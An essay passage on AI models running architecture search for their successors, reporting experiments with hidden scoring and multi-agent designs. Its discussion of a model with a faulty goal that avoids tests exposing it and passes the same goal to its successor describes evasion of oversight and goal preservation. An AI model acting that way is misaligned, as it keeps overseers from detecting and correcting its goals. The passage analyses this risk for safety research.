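At present, people usually choose what an architecture search should optimize. Their judgement is imperfect, but it comes from a different source than the network's bias, so they may notice a failure that the network would not. If a trained model chose the candidates, wrote the tests and interpreted the results, its explicit prior would influence every part of the search. The model's bias from training could then affect its successor's architecture, even if nobody kept the old weights.

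Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. The models had only a general description of the goal and had to decide what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scores while they worked.

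In almost every run, the models made their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the real ones. A test taken from the training data can't reveal a failure on cases that those data leave out, as with the left and right architectures.

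The models also had trouble interpreting results. The best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. This fault does lower measured scores, and developers can train models to avoid it.

Using several AI researchers helps correct a mistaken assumption only if some of them don't share it. Liu and colleagues used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and got better designs by giving them different backgrounds. But the backgrounds were only instructions, so all 16 agents, and the agents that reviewed their proposals, would have shared any assumption the model makes regardless of instructions. The training runs provided a check on such assumptions because their results didn't depend on what the agents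 believed.

Goals add a further difficulty. A model whose goal is to find the most accurate architecture has a reason to look for tests that its own design would fail, but a model with a faulty goal has no reason to look for tests that would expose that goal, just as Gandhi has no reason to take the pill. It might sincerely improve its successor's mathematics and memory while ensuring that the successor has the same goal. None of the experiments described here tested for this, because people set the goal in all of them.

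Christiano's proposal that an AI defer to human judgement would help with unmeasured faults only where people can tell which answer is better. A model could make that easier by training many different architectures on the same data, running them on questions without known answers, and asking people to decide wherever the architectures disagree. With the left and right architectures, this would pick out the eight cases that need a label. It would miss any fault that all the architectures share, because they would all give the same wrong answer.
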